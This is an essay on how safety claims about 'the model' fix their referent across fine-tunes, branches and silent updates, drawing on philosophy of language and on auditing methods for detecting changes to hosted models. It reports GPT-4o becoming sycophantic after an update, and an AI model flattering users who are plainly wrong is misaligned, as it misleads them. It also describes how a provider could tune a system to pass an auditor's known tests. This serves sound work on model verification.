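The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then 2 × 10²⁵ to train it further, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model even though neither stage would have been enough alone. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition.

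The reading of "the model" matters directly under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. "Orrery could never help to build a nerve agent" might be true of *a* but false of the lineage. The bill defines an AI model as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system" and defines "model weight" separately, so a court would have some reason to look beyond the weights. That still wouldn't settle whether the statement covered later versions.

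### Two fine-tunes on the same day

In July, instead of releasing b, the company releases two fine-tunes of a on the same day. It calls both of them Orrery and serves b₁ to some customers and b₂ to others. A certain prompt gets b₁ to do X, but nothing gets b₂ to do it. If the company had released only one of them, the lineage view would have counted that one as the next stage of Orrery. Each has an equally good claim, but accepting both leads to a contradiction:

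1. The thing called Orrery in January is the thing that has the weights b₁ in July.
2. The thing called Orrery in January is the thing that has the weights b₂ in July.
3. So the thing that has the weights b₁ is the thing that has the weights b₂.
4. But in July the first can do X and the second can't.

We could avoid this by saying that only one of them is Orrery, but nothing about them favours one over the other. Or we could say that neither is, and that Orrery ended in July. But then whether b₁ continues Orrery would depend on whether the company also released b₂, perhaps in another country, which seems irrelevant to b₁.

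In a milder case that Ferrario discusses, a company deploys an assistant that answers general-knowledge questions, then sets up a second copy for a country with stricter rules. Engineers fine-tune the second copy on regional data, add content moderation and write a new contract on user safety. The chief executive and the lawyers call it "just another version", while the engineers say there are now two systems. Ferrario thinks metaphysics may support the engineers, and by his criterion the new contract is enough to make them two systems, because their profiles differ. But if b₁ and b₂ share a profile and a level, and X falls outside the contracts, the criterion counts them as the same system even though only one does X. Ferrario could answer that they are the same only *as systems of a certain kind*, but a customer who wants to know about X will still need to distinguish them.

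David Lewis offered one answer to such puzzles in his work on people who divide in two. Applied here, his answer is that there were two lineages all along, one consisting of a followed by b₁ and the other of a followed by b₂. They shared their weights until July, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, so nobody could have told them apart in January. This removes the contradiction, because steps 1 and 2 are about different things. But it makes the counting odd, since an auditor who said in January that she was testing one model was testing two, because of a decision the company made six months later. The name "Orrery" was also ambiguous in January, and "Orrery will never do X" was true of one lineage and false of the other.

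Another answer, which the philosopher Theodore Sider defended for ordinary objects, is that names refer to stages. "Orrery" in January refers to the stage that has the weights a. To say that Orrery will do X is to say that some later stage, connected to this one in the right way, does X. The connection works like Lewis's counterpart relation but runs across time, and one stage can have two successors. Let C(s, a, t, w) mean that s are released weights that continue a at time t in situation w. The safety claim is then:

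∀w∈R ∀t ∀s [C(s, a, t, w) → ¬X(s, t, w)]

In words, no released weights that continue a would do X at any time in any admitted situation. The claim is false, because b₁ continues a and does X. It doesn't matter that b₂ also continues a. This answer keeps the January count at one, but it makes "Orrery will do X" and "Orrery will resist the prompt" both true in January, since each has a successor that makes it true. We also have to say what counts as continuing a, and the choice between closeness of weights and closeness of behaviour is as open here as it was for counterparts in other possible situations.

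For a claim containing "never", the two answers lead to much the same advice. If "Orrery" is ambiguous between two lineages, a careful speaker will make the claim only if it is true of both. If it refers to a stage, the claim is true only if all the successors avoid X. Either way, the company has to check every branch, and a clean result for b₂ does not show that b₁ avoids X.

The company could also settle the matter by stipulation, announcing that b₁ is Orrery and b₂ is a new product called Orrery Lite. The Commission's guidelines are also a stipulation, but they would place both fine-tunes in the lifecycle of one model, because the same provider made both from the same pre-training run. That is acceptable for paperwork, since one set of documents can describe two releases.

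It is riskier to let a developer decide which branch its own safety claim was about. Suppose customers discover in August that b₁ does X, and the company then announces that b₂ was the real Orrery. The January claim still counts as true, although half the hospitals that relied on it are using weights that do X. A stipulation protects the hospitals only if the company makes it before anyone knows which fine-tune will fail.

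## The view that context decides, so claims should state their referent

On a fourth view, "the model" has no single referent in safety claims. Its referent varies with the setting, so speakers should state it where a lot depends on the answer. If the company had done so in its January announcement, it would have less room to choose its branch in August. Ristea and Mavroudis defend the practical recommendation for AI evaluations. The linguistic claim comes from an older dispute about phrases like "the table".

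### One phrase in two documents

On Russell's analysis, "The table is covered with books" literally implies that only one table exists, which no speaker intends. Philosophers call phrases like "the table" incomplete descriptions because they fit many things and listeners have to supply the rest, perhaps as "the table over there". "The model" is incomplete in the same way, since a developer has many checkpoints and often several products.

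Suppose Orrery's head of safety writes two documents in launch week. In a test report she writes, "The model refused all 10,000 requests," and means the weights a as they ran on the test machines. In a press release she writes, "The model is available in forty countries," and means the service. She hasn't contradicted herself, and readers easily understand both documents. If the phrase must always have the same referent, one of these sentences is loose talk. If context decides the referent, both can be taken literally, and each of the other three views is right about some documents.

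It is harder to say what in the context decides the referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that there is no principled way to choose among completions of a phrase, and that the speaker may not have one in mind. The head of safety could complete hers as "the model we tested" or "the model we sell as Orrery". In January both refer to a, so she has no reason to choose. By July they refer to different models, and her readers may already have relied on different completions.

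Some philosophers compare incomplete descriptions to "Everyone came to the party", where the conversation limits who counts as everyone. The limits may shift within a sentence. "The dogs barked at the dogs" can be about two groups of dogs, and an engineer can say "the model graded the model's answers" when one system marks another's work. But it is disputed whether the limits do shift in such sentences, and the encyclopedia raises the question of what independent evidence could show that they do.

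Context sometimes fails to settle what a claim refers to. *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a room with many tables, some covered with books and some not, where nothing makes one table more relevant than the others. In that room, "The table is covered with books" is unintelligible. A safety claim about "the model" on a web page that lists six models may have the same problem. People in the room would ask "Which table?", but a customer may assume that the claim is about the model he uses.

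### Smith's murderer

Even when listeners know how to complete a description, speakers can use it in two ways. *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) illustrates them with the sentence "Smith's murderer is insane". If we find Smith, a lovable man, brutally murdered and have no idea who killed him, we may say this to mean that whoever did it is insane. Donnellan calls this the attributive use. If Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in court, we may say the same sentence to mean that Jones is insane. This is the referential use, in which the description serves only to pick someone out, and "Jones" or "that man" would do as well.

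The two cases differ if Smith killed himself. In the first, we called nobody insane. In the second, we called Jones insane, and he could fairly complain. We couldn't defend ourselves by pointing out that he didn't murder Smith. The same difference arises with questions. If a guest at a party asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" about someone whose glass contains water, another guest can still answer. But suppose the chairman of a teetotallers' union asks it because he has heard that somebody is drinking at the annual party. If nobody is, his question has no straightforward answer.

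Donnellan thought this counted against Russell, whose theory has no place for the referential use. Kripke replied in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), describing his conclusions as methodological. He argued only that Donnellan's examples don't refute Russell, not that Russell was right. He used the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. A burglar who says "The cops are around the corner" may mean that it is time to leave, but the sentence itself doesn't mean that.

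Kripke drew the same distinction for reference. The semantic referent is what the words pick out under the rules of the language, and the speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words pick out. In the courtroom, "Smith's murderer" semantically refers to whoever killed Smith, if anyone did, but the speaker is referring to Jones.

One reason to prefer this account is that the same thing happens with names. Someone sees Johnson raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says that Jones is working up a sweat. Nobody concludes that "Jones" has a second meaning that refers to Johnson. Kripke thought we should be equally slow to find two meanings in "the", and called positing ambiguities when in trouble "the lazy man's approach to philosophy". Donnellan himself had denied that the words are ambiguous in meaning, and suggested one might call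 the sentence "pragmatically ambiguous".

### A checkpoint that the company never released

In November, the company gives an outside evaluator access to checkpoint d, which it expects to launch as Orrery. She tests it and reports, "The model refuses to help with nerve agents." In December the company drops d because it is too slow, and in January it launches checkpoint a instead. Nobody tells the evaluator, and the company publishes her report beside the launch announcement.

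If she was reporting what she saw, she used "the model" referentially and her sentence is about d. She would also have wrongly called d "the model they are about to launch", as someone might call an innocent Jones the murderer. But she might instead have known that the company puts a strict filter on everything it launches, and meant that whatever it launched would therefore refuse. In that case she used the phrase attributively, and was talking about a model she had never seen. Her belief that the company would launch d doesn't settle which use it was because, as Donnellan points out, a speaker can use a description attributively while believing that a particular person fits it.

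Kripke distinguishes what a speaker's words refer to from what the speaker means to refer to. Suppose she wrote "the model that the company launches in January" in full, with d in mind. Her words refer to a. If d refuses and a helps, what she wrote is false, although what she meant is true. The reverse can also happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a courtroom case from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby in which the man in the dock is innocent and sane, while the real murderer is at large and insane. In the same way, if d helps with nerve agents in ways the evaluator missed and a refuses, her sentence is true because a, which she never tested, refuses.

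One of Kripke's arguments also applies here. Somebody says, "Her husband is kind to her," about a man who isn't her husband, and someone replies, "No, he isn't; the man you're referring to isn't her husband." The "he" in this reply refers to the real husband, even though the first speaker was talking about another man. A colleague could similarly tell the evaluator, "No, it doesn't refuse; the one you tested isn't the one they launched," where "it" refers to the launched model. Kripke thought that an ambiguity in the description couldn't explain such exchanges.

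But the evaluator wrote only "the model", which makes her case less clear than the example of Smith's murderer. Both d and a are models, so her words fit both equally well until something completes them. If her intentions help to complete them, the words may refer to d, in which case what she wrote matches what she meant. Kripke conceded that incomplete descriptions might force us to accept a referential interpretation. The philosopher Stephen Neale replied that a detective who stands over a body and says only "The murderer is insane" also uses an incomplete description, without having anyone particular in mind. So the incompleteness of "the model" doesn't show that the evaluator was referring to d.

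The hospital's purchasing officer needs to know which system was tested and whether it is the one he is buying. He can't recover the tester's intentions from a one-line quotation, and learning that her words refer to a wouldn't help him, because her tests are evidence only about d.

### Trained in spring, updated in autumn

Context can also supply more than one referent within a single sentence. Suppose a reviewer writes of Orrery, "It was trained in spring, updated in autumn and costs five dollars." "Trained" applies to weights. On the strict view, updating a set of weights produces a different set, so "updated" fits a lineage or a product better. Five dollars is the price of some amount of use, so "costs" applies to the service. Most readers won't notice anything odd about the single "it".

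The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg studied words of this kind. "Newspaper" can mean a copy that gets wet in the rain or the company that prints it. "Bank" has two unrelated meanings, and a sentence that uses both sounds like a joke, as in "The bank is muddy and charges high fees". If "model" were ambiguous like "bank", the reviewer's sentence should sound like a joke too. It doesn't, which suggests that "model" has one flexible meaning. The test isn't decisive, though, because related senses sometimes clash as well, as in "The newspaper is soaking wet and has sacked its editor", which is at least strained.

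Nunberg later argued that in some cases the subject of a sentence keeps its usual referent and the predicate takes on an extended meaning. A driver who hands his key to an attendant may say, "I am parked out back." He can add "and have been waiting for fifteen minutes", but not "and may not start". This suggests that "I" refers to the driver throughout, and that "parked out back" applies to him through his car. Someone who thinks that "the model" always names weights could similarly argue that the weights "cost five dollars" because the service that runs them does. So the reviewer's sentence doesn't refute the fixed view, although "updated in autumn" is harder to explain this way than the price.

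Words can also gain new senses through use. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of "beg the question", which once meant only to assume a premise that is up for debate. So many people used it to mean "raise the question" that it now has both meanings, although no single speaker could have caused the change. "Model" has probably spread from weights to services in a similar way. If so, the company's press office isn't misusing the word, and its engineers can't make it unambiguous for the public by using it strictly themselves.

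Some verbs narrow down what "the model" refers to, and others don't. "Trained" points to weights or a lineage, and "costs" points to a service. The verb phrase usually guides readers in this way, but in a safety claim like "the model could never do X", it doesn't help because it makes sense for all three. A sentence that combines different kinds of claims may even mislead readers. From "Orrery passed our tests in January, gained web search in July and could never do X", a reader may well conclude that the tests covered the July system.

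### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis start from how ordinary software security avoids this problem. A public record of a software flaw lists the versions it affects, and an audit of a device's built-in software cites a hash. Neither makes the software secure, but both let a later reader tell whether a given system is the one discussed. Their framework for AI uses the function r(i; c), which they call a resolution, and the stability of an identifier i over a range of contexts C, such as a time window, a jurisdiction or a population of users. A claim about the system identified by i, for use in C, is bound if i is stable over C and resolves to a configuration, and unbound otherwise.

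Stability is relative to a context. If the company moves "orrery-latest" in July, the alias is stable from January to June but not from January to December. The same safety claim is therefore bound for a customer on a three-month trial and unbound for a hospital with a three-year contract. Ristea and Mavroudis ask only that the reference be stable over the context in which people will use the claim, not that every identifier be permanent. In Git, for example, a branch name is meant to move as work continues, while a tag stays fixed by convention and a commit hash by construction.

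They then split the claim that a system has property P into two assertions:

1. Some configuration underwent evaluation and had P. This is the substantive assertion.
2. When people use i in C, they reach that configuration. This is the referential assertion.

Suppose another laboratory repeats the auditor's tests in August through orrery-latest, and the system does X. If the alias had been stable, the different results would mean that either the auditor was wrong or the two teams measured differently. But the company moved the alias, so it is also possible that the auditor was right about a and the laboratory tested b. The laboratory can't rule this out from the identifier alone. A claim that doesn't state its referent may be true of some system, but later readers can't tell which.

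Read literally, the definition of a bound claim covers the evaluator's report on d. She reached d in November by a private route, but from January to June orrery-latest always leads to a. Because the alias leads to a single configuration throughout those months, the claim that orrery-latest refuses to help with nerve agents is bound, although nobody who uses the alias reaches the system she tested. The report does fail the referential assertion, which requires r(i; c) = s₀ for every c in C, where s₀ is the configuration that underwent evaluation. Here s₀ is d's configuration and r(i; c) is a's. Ristea and Mavroudis clearly intend this requirement, because one of their main examples is an auditor who tests a model before release and wants to know whether the public version is the same.

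Applying the framework also requires deciding which changes count. Ristea and Mavroudis say that stability fails when an identifier reaches "materially different" configurations, so moving the service to an identical machine presumably makes no difference. But if the company calls a new filter immaterial because the system still has P, it can know that only by testing for P again, which makes the old test redundant. The company should therefore list in advance the components whose replacement ends the claim.

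This standard is hard to meet for hosted systems. Ristea and Mavroudis surveyed the configuration labels that OpenAI attaches to its responses and found that the labels kept changing, even under dated snapshot names. They propose technical remedies for providers and outsiders.

### A claim with its referent stated

The announcement at the launch was "The model could never guide a novice through making a nerve agent." A version that states its referent, dates and admitted circumstances might read:

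> Between 1 and 19 December, an outside auditor sent 10,000 text prompts to configuration K. K consists of the weights with the hash published below, the launch system prompt and filters, and the default settings, without tools. No answer contained instructions that a novice could follow to make a nerve agent. We expect the same result for any text prompt a customer sends to K. From 15 January to 30 June, the identifier "orrery-a" will route only to K. This statement does not cover further training, added tools, copies that other people run, or later releases of Orrery.

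The first two sentences make the substantive claim, which another laboratory could check against the auditor's records. The third states what "could" covers, and it goes well beyond the evidence. Suppose the 10,000 prompts were a random sample of what customers send. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of no failures would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. The auditor could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million prompts. People who want a nerve agent also don't choose their prompts at random. The company needs further argument to support "any text prompt", and the rewritten claim makes that easier to see.

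The fourth sentence makes the referential assertion as a commitment, which the company can break without making the auditor's results any less accurate. Because the commitment ends on 30 June and the last sentence excludes later releases, the purchasing officer can see that he has no assurance from July onwards, and he can ask for a new statement or a contract term before he signs. The new claim covers only five and a half months, so it is much weaker than the original "never", but the company has better grounds for it.

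### When readers drop the qualifications

One objection is that nobody will repeat a statement like this. A newspaper will print "Orrery can't help make nerve agents", the sales staff will say the same, and most customers will see only that.

Kripke's reply to Donnellan suggests that careful wording wouldn't fix this even if people did repeat it. As *Kripke on Donnellan* explains, he imagined a language without the word "the", whose speakers have to say that there is a unique man in the corner drinking a martini, and that every man in the corner drinking a martini is interesting. He expected them to sometimes say this anyway with a particular man in mind, who might be drinking water. Spelling out a sentence settles what its words refer to, but speakers can still use it to talk about something else. A salesman could quote all five sentences about K and still leave his customer thinking about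 Orrery in general.

The defender replies that the full statement can still be checked. If the hospital complains in August, nobody has to argue about what "the model" meant in January, because the statement identifies K and applies only until 30 June. A journalist or regulator can also compare an advertisement with the full statement to see what the advertisement left out.

This answers the objection for people who will go back to the text, such as auditors, courts and large customers, but does little for someone who relied on the headline. It could even help a company that advertises with the short claim and defends itself with the long one. A company can reduce this risk by publishing its own short version that follows from the full statement, such as "Orrery's January release passed our nerve-agent tests". If people shorten that to "Orrery passed its nerve-agent tests", they drop the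 date but still repeat a claim about tests, not about what could never happen.

The purchasing officer can read that orrery-a will point to K until 30 June, but he sees only its answers, so he would need the company's help or other evidence to check whether it still does.

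## Silent updates under an unchanged name

A provider can change configuration K without changing the name orrery-a. It might put different weights behind the name, run the same weights on new software or hardware or with a new system prompt, or start sending some customers' requests to a different machine or model. The effect on the auditor's December results depends on the change. If the weights change, the results describe weights that are no longer in use. If only the software, hardware or system prompt changes, the results describe the current weights, but under conditions that no longer hold. If the routing changes, the results may still describe what one hospital gets but not what another gets.

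### GPT-4o in April 2025

Ristea and Mavroudis recount a case in which the model itself changed. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable and avoided conflict. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to signals of users' short-term approval, and rolled it back within four days. Because the name "GPT-4o" stayed the same, users couldn't tell which version was answering them, and researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

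People noticed this update because flattery shows up in ordinary conversation. If an update had made GPT-4o slightly more willing to help with nerve agents, hardly anyone would have asked the questions that would reveal it.

In a second case, reports emerged in late December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as a remedy. A regulator would need to know both to judge whether the remedy worked.

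Researchers often cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) report in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the study found differences of as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers. But OpenAI openly distinguished these versions, so the study is evidence that versions differ, not that OpenAI changed one silently. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the study, because OpenAI has retired both versions.

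### New behaviour from the same weights

Behaviour can also change when the weights don't, for example when someone edits the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were later blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

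Serving software can have a similar effect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which running a model on different software changed its outputs, although the weights and settings stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues found what may be a real-world example at the hosting company Chutes. The probabilities one model assigned to possible next tokens stayed the same, but the tokens themselves changed. They suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer, which converts between text and the numbered tokens a model works with.

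How such a change affects an earlier claim depends on R, the set of circumstances that "could" covers. Suppose Orrery's developer rewrites the system prompt in April, and the weights a then start to do X. If R included other system prompts, January's claim was false from the start and the auditor's tests missed it. If R included only the launch prompt, the claim is still true, but it no longer covers the conditions in which customers use Orrery.

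### OpenAI's configuration codes

OpenAI attaches a short code, the "system_fingerprint", to responses from one of its older interfaces. According to its documentation, the code identifies the configuration that served the request. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names, between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They used the same prompt and settings every time and sent the requests in batches of 100 from one US account, so any variation in the codes came from OpenAI's side.

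| Name requested | Distinct codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The codes seem to depend partly on which model answers and partly on something that varies a great deal within one dated snapshot. The alias gpt-4o and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 codes, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November snapshots shared no codes with any other name.

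OpenAI hasn't published exactly what a new code means. It might mean new weights, an update to the serving software or a different group of machines, and the survey did not compare the answers that came with different codes. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code can't serve as a stable reference for safety claims. They are right, since an auditor who started again at every new code would never finish. Their conclusion that dated snapshots do not lead to a consistent configuration is less certain, because they define an identifier as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. The 37 codes for the May snapshot might stand for 37 groups of machines that behave alike.

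Chauvin and colleagues monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its output, which is some evidence that a snapshot can behave steadily for months. Their monitoring ended before the fingerprint survey began, so it doesn't show how the snapshot behaved while Ristea and Mavroudis were collecting codes.

OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses interface. Customers who use that interface have to look for changes in the answers themselves.

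### Looking for changes in the answers

One way to do this is to collect answers at two dates and test whether they could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this model equality testing. As Chauvin and colleagues describe the test, an auditor sends a set of prompts to both systems, or to one system at two dates, and compares the answers position by position. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy then combines the comparisons:

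average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

This is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution, and it grows as they diverge. The auditor needs only text and a reference sample she trusts. Bruckner (2026) reports in *One Token Is Enough* that Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 did not match the developer's own weights.

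Chauvin and colleagues get more information from each request by using log probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some providers will return the logarithms of the highest ones. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and repeats this several times. Later she does the same again. For each candidate token i she works out the average log probability in the first batch, a₁(i), and in the second, a₂(i). With n candidates, the statistic is:

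S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Suppose there are two candidates, and the average log probability moves from −0.5 to −0.8 for one and from −1.2 to −1.0 for the other. Then S = (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. Log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the auditor needs to know whether 0.25 is unusual. She mixes the two batches, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates S. If only 1% of the random splits give a value at least as large as hers, a gap this large would be rare without a real change.

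Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models. They measured how often a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and model equality testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with the first method and $146 with the second. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra parameters and alters the model far less.

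They then monitored 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. So a hosting company can change what it runs under a model's name even when the published weights stay the same. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers contacted four providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

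The method can't tell new weights from new infrastructure. It also works only where providers return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to more than 60 providers, 23% of the reachable services did. A provider can also make the probe harder to use. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

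### Random numbers as fingerprints

Bruckner's method doesn't need log probabilities or long answers. It relies on the biases language models show when asked to choose at random, which differ from model to model. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. He put ten such requests, for things such as numbers, colours and animals, to 165 models in four languages. For each of the 40 combinations of request and language, he compared the models' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap.

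The median distance, averaged over all 40 questions, was 0.140 between two samples from the same model, 0.227 between the same model at two different providers, and 0.463 between different models. To verify a model's identity, an auditor collects a reference from a source she trusts, then accepts the provider's claim if the distance is below some threshold. At the threshold where the two errors are equally common, Bruckner's test rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With eight of the questions, or about 120 requests, both error rates are 10.6%.

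These error rates do not measure how often the test would catch a silent update, because the false claims in Bruckner's trials all involved two different models from the catalogue. An update often puts a fine-tune of the old weights behind the same name, and the fine-tune may give random numbers very similar to the old model's. Bruckner also did not measure how fingerprints drift over several months, and he left out models that always reason before they answer.

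Another difficulty is that a model's "random" choices depend on the conversation so far, as Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints*. Asked for a random digit, one Gemma model gave 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. If an auditor had taken the reference from new conversations, the random-number test would have wrongly flagged this Gemma as a different model in every long session, and Claude Sonnet in 28% of them. Model equality testing did worse, rejecting the genuine model in at least 55% of repetitions for each of the nine models Tian tried.

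Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the developer's official service several times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out among the official ones. On two closed models, this test wrongly flagged about 6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns. It can expose a reseller that swaps models, but not a developer that replaces a with b, because the official service then gives b's answers too. The hospital's purchasing officer would need to collect his reference answers in January, while the service still runs a under that name, and repeat exactly the same requests later.

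### Allowing for honest differences

A provider can serve the advertised weights faithfully and still choose its own settings. API-TAIL, the method that Mei and colleagues developed at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to ignore such differences and detect only other models. The auditor runs the advertised weights herself and uses them to score each answer from the provider. Let sₜ be the surprise of the token at position t, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability the advertised model gave it. Let Hₜ be the surprise one would expect there on average, and σₜ² its variance. The answer's score is:

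z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

A high z means the advertised model would be unlikely to write that answer. These scores also depend on the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its tokens. The auditor doesn't know what temperature the provider uses, so she chooses the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. Then she counts the answers that still score above 3. She has already measured this count for the genuine weights under 16 to 19 different configurations and used those runs to set a limit. She flags the provider only if its count exceeds that limit. In one set of tests with short answers, the limit was 7 out of 200.

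Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, the test's detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. The test did worst when the other model was the previous release of the same model. For long answers from one source of that release, the detection rate was at most 7% at every substitution rate Mei and colleagues tried.

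That is a serious weakness for anyone worried about updates, since an update replaces one release with a neighbouring one. The tests cover providers that replace between 5% and 25% of answers, but a silent update may replace all of them, and the temperature adjustment might then absorb part of the difference. The auditor must also have the advertised weights, so a customer can't use the method on a closed model.

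The methods also differ in what they count as a change. Chauvin and colleagues want an alarm for any systematic difference in output, whatever its source. Mei and colleagues count a new default system prompt, a penalty on repeated words and weights stored in four bits as honest configurations, so they want no alarm for these. A service could therefore fail the first test and pass the second without either test being wrong. The first test suits an auditor who thinks a safety claim is about a configuration, and the second suits one who thinks it is about weights, though on the strict view four-bit weights are already different weights.

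### Proof from the hardware

All these tests infer a model's identity from a sample of its answers. A provider that knows which questions the auditor will ask could tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions public, so that others can repeat the test, and others secret. If only the secret questions show a change, the provider has probably adapted to the public ones.

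Their stronger remedy is cryptographic attestation, which requires the provider's help. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that its operator can't alter unnoticed. When the model starts up, the provider commits to particular weights and settings, and the hardware issues a report that ties them to a key, which signs every answer. The auditor who tested K in December keeps K's report. In July the purchasing officer checks that the answers he receives carry a signature tied to the same report, and neither of them needs to see the weights.

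If the signatures match, all of the auditor's evidence about K carries over, including evidence about questions that nobody has asked since December. Matching answers to "x" or to requests for random numbers aren't enough to carry that evidence over, because two models may agree on those prompts and still answer differently about nerve agents. A failed match doesn't show that the new system is more dangerous than K, because a harmless software patch also changes the report.

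Attestation relies on the provider to set up the system honestly, so it would not stop a dishonest provider that controlled the whole process. It also needs special hardware and a way of managing keys that, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, AI services don't yet have. A provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from weights with a certain hash, without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, far too slow for a chat service.

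### What a test of a closed model supports

Michaelov and colleagues ask what researchers can legitimately conclude from tests on a closed model, which turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. They describe three problems: the system may change between tests, an outsider can't tell which component produced a behaviour, and the provider withholds information such as the full probabilities of possible answers. Because the system may change, they say, findings reliably apply only to the runs the researchers observed.

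They make an exception for existence proofs, which matters for safety claims. If a tester gets a hosted model to write a working virus in January, that one example shows that some system could do it, whatever updates follow. If she tries and fails, she has learned much less about what the model can do in July, because a claim that it could never write a virus has to hold in every admitted circumstance on every later date. Even a successful test in January doesn't show that whatever system is behind the name in July can still write viruses.

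For anything beyond an existence proof, Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time and give trustworthy assurances of both. They know of no provider that does all this. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each identifier, which partly meets the first condition but doesn't cover the whole configuration.

Until providers do more, researchers can at least be precise about what they tested. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) identify each model only by the name they sent to OpenRouter, and they warn that OpenRouter may send requests for the same name to different machines or quantised copies over time. They also report that a provider withdrew Llama 3.1 405B before they could retest it with corrected prompts.

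The rule that findings apply only to the observed runs is a reasonable standard of proof, but a customer may accept a probability instead. Monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues allows a very rough estimate. They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at that constant rate, a service would have about a two in three chance (e^(−0.86 × 5.5/12)) of going from mid-January to the end of June without one, and about an 8% chance of going the length of a three-year contract.

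Rates differed widely between providers, though. Fireworks' 14 services each changed 2.2 times a year on average, while OpenAI's 19 showed no change in a combined 6.9 years. The researchers also counted only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller updates.

### The four views after an update

Suppose a tester announced in early April 2025 that "GPT-4o never flatters users who are plainly wrong". Suppose also that this was true of the weights in use at the time, false of the updated weights, and true again after the rollback.

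On the view that "GPT-4o" names a fixed set of weights, the announcement stayed true throughout, but for a few days it didn't cover the weights users were getting answers from. When OpenAI rolled the update back, the announcement applied to what users were getting again, provided the same weights returned. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of GPT-4o. A defender of the fixed view would say those evaluations remained valid, but for weights that users could no longer reach.

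If "GPT-4o" refers to whichever model has that name at the time, the announcement was false. "Never" included the days when the update was live, and the rollback can't change what GPT-4o did on those days. The tester had no way of knowing this when she spoke. She could have avoided the mistake by claiming only that GPT-4o did not flatter users on the day she tested it.

The lineage view also makes her announcement false if the updated weights descended from the earlier ones, as the phrase "training update" suggests. This view best fits how people described the episode, since they said that GPT-4o had *become* too agreeable. The rollback is harder to describe. If avoiding flattery was one of GPT-4o's commitments and the update lowered its trustworthiness level, Ferrario's criterion implies that the original system ended in April. Because he requires a continuous path, the rollback would not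 have brought it back, although most people would say that GPT-4o recovered.

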